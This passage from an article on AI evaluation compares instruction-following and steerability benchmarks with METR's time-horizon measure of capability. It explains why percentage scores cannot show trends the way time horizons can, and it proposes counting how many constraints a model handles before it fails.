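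In version 5.0.1, IFBench is only an additional test outside the index, but a high score on the index still requires some steerability. Of the nine tests that Artificial Analysis describes in its methodology, one, a test of office software, gives zero for any task in which the agent breaks a guardrail. Another gives credit for an answer only if it meets every item on a rubric. Each of these two tests is worth 5% of the total.

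The index can't show a trend over time either. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on June 9, 60 a week later and 62 by September, because the company changed the tests and then the models that grade them. To plot capability against steerability over time, someone would have to run old and new models on the same versions of both tests.

### Percentages and time horizons

METR publishes a capability measure, the time horizon, that allows comparisons over time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year.

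Instruction-following scores can't keep multiplying the way time horizons can, because they are capped at 100%. A model that scores 83% on IFBench can't double its score, however much it improves. Suppose time horizons grow tenfold in a year while instruction-following scores rise from 80% to 90%. That rise halves the number of failures, but we can't tell from these figures how much growth in time horizon would be equivalent, so they don't show that steerability is falling behind.

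A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes, while a time horizon measures how hard tasks can get, in terms of their length, before the model's success rate falls to 50%. A longer time horizon is therefore weak evidence of dependability, because a model whose horizon doubles still fails half the time on tasks of the new length.

Steerability tests could use the same approach. Vasileva recorded how many constraints it took before each model began failing most of its tasks. Unlike a percentage, that number has no upper limit, so researchers could track whether it doubles and how quickly. An extra constraint isn't equivalent to an extra hour of work, but researchers could test whether models that gain on one measure also gain on the other. They would need to run successive model releases on both tests, with lists of constraints long enough that even the best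 models fail.
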